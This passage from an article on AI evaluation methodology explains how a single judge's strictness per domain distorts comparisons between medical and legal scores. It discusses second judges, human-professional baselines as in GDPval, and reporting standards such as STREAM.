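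An evaluator with such a result could replace the borrowed variance with a smaller one estimated from the project's own data. The check would not show whether chemists are stricter than consultants, because nobody in *ProfBench* re-marked work from another field.

### Hiring a second judge who works in both domains

A physician who also practices law could judge 100 medical and 100 legal responses. The evaluator might use these verdicts to link the two original judges, as discussed earlier for bridge judges. With the HealthBench variances, the margin of error for the gap between domains would be about ±14 points.

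Comparing the second judge's own pass rates in the two domains is simpler and, in this case, more precise. The same person gave all 200 verdicts, so any severity that is the same in both domains cancels out, and the margin is about ±11 points. The link is less precise because it adds the random errors of the physician and the lawyer. Their 1,000 verdicts reduce the sampling error in each domain, but with these variances the reduction is too small to offset the added error.

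Both calculations assume that the second judge is equally strict in medicine and law. If the strictness of people qualified in both fields typically differs by about 5 points between the two, in either direction, the margin for the direct comparison grows from ±11 to ±14. The evaluator can't detect such a difference from one person's verdicts. Two judges qualified in both fields would be much better than one, because the evaluator could check whether they find the same gap between the domains.

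For the same 200 extra verdicts, common responses and a second judge give roughly similar precision. The choice depends on whether it is easier to find responses that both original judges understand or a person who understands both fields.

### Comparing the model with human professionals

Another way to cancel severity is to have each judge also score work by human professionals. Suppose the evaluator in the running example mixes 100 answers by physicians and 100 by lawyers with the model's answers in each domain, without telling the judges which are which. The physician judge gives the physicians' answers an average of 4.3, and the lawyer judge gives the lawyers' answers an average of 3.8.

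| | Medicine (physician) | Law (lawyer) |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Model A minus humans | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Model A's raw score was 0.7 points lower in law than in medicine, but its gap to professionals was only 0.2 points larger in law. With 100 responses in each group, the margin of error for this 0.2-point difference is ±0.4 points, so the scores don't clearly show that the model is further below the professional standard in law.

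*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published example of this approach. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own work and produced the finished documents, spreadsheets or other files. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation then ranked the models' work against the human version without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

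A strict expert and a lenient one can easily agree on which of two documents is better, so their severity has little effect on the ranking, but it can affect the number of ties. An expert who calls any two acceptable documents equal will raise the combined share of wins and ties, which is a reason to report the two separately.

Experts also disagree about which document is better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts, calculated as 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged 70.8%, while two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. When other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in 23% of their ratings. A single expert per occupation would therefore be a weak basis for a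 comparison, even with severity mostly removed.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who dislikes AI writing could recognize it and mark it down. This bias would not cancel out, so it would distort a comparison between occupations if, for example, lawyers disliked AI writing more than nurses did.

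The most serious limitation is that the human standard may differ by occupation. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, but the minimum was four, and an occupation could have as few as five experts. If an evaluation recruited outstanding lawyers and ordinary physicians, the model would look worse in law even if its work were equally good in both fields. The comparison also shows only how close the model comes to the professionals in each field, not whether its legal advice is as safe as its medical advice. In a field where professionals often make mistakes, a model can match them and still be unsafe.

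*GDPval*'s win rates varied between occupations, but the public set has only five tasks for each. Three experts graded each of three attempts per task, which makes 45 comparisons per model and occupation. If those comparisons were independent, the margin for a difference between two occupations would be about ±21 percentage points. If all nine comparisons on a task gave the same result, it would be about ±62. The true margin lies between these, so differences between single occupations are weak evidence.

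Human baselines are also expensive. The professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361. At that rate, 100 tasks in each of two domains would cost about $72,000, plus another $17,000 for one expert to make each comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these figures, which use median wages, probably understate the cost of such experienced people. Short answers to patients' or clients' questions would cost far less to produce. An evaluator who already needs to compare the model with professionals can adjust for severity at no extra cost.

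### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison between domains only if the developer explains who did the scoring. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the most detailed standard for reporting this, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover how to report tests for dangerous chemical or biological capabilities in AI models, and most of the criteria on human grading apply equally well to medicine or law.

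For tests that human experts grade, STREAM asks developers to report:

- the graders' qualifications, institutional affiliations and number, and how the developer recruited them
- the grading instructions, whether grading was blind, how many graders scored each item independently, and how the developer resolved disagreements
- a statistic for agreement between graders, such as Krippendorff's alpha, or a description of their disagreements if no statistic is suitable

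STREAM also calls for a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and for the number, qualifications and scores of the people in any human baseline.

A developer could meet all these requirements and still mislead readers about a gap between domains. None of them requires the developer to report which grader scored which domain, or whether the confidence interval accounts for differences between graders. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the interval comes from ten runs of the same test, so it captures variation in the model's answers but not in the judges' standards. The developer in the earlier example could report a margin of ±5 points and comply. STREAM is a reporting standard, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a flawed evaluation can satisfy it.

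Developers have not always reported even the basics. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked reports on three models from spring 2025, before STREAM existed: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, eight were fully met by at least one evaluation, and seven were not even partially met by any. Reporting may have improved since, and Reed and colleagues had the impression it was already becoming more detailed.

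Reed and colleagues disclose that their own study had a small version of this problem. Two analysts independently assessed most of the evaluations, but for lack of time only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report, which did worst. All three researchers then reviewed that assessment together, which reduces the risk that the result is due to one analyst's strictness.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), a group of national AI institutes asks evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error. When each domain has only one judge, that judge's severity is one of the largest sources of error.

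For such an evaluation, a developer should add four things to the STREAM items: a table of which judge scored which domain and model, the comparisons between models within each domain, the margin for any gap between domains with and without severity, and the severity gap that would erase the finding. The developer should also publish the individual scores with an anonymous code for each judge, so that other researchers can try different assumptions. For the physician and the lawyer with 500 verdicts each, the main result would fit in a short paragraph:

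One physician judged 500 medical responses, and one lawyer judged 500 legal responses. The model met the standard in 85% of the medical responses and 70% of the legal ones. If the lawyer is 15 points stricter than the physician, the model is equally good in both domains. The 95% margin of error for the gap is ±5 points if we consider only these two judges, but ±19 points if we want to know what other physicians and lawyers would find. The wider margin assumes that severity varies as much as it did among HealthBench physicians, that the two professions are equally strict on average, and that the criteria are equally demanding.
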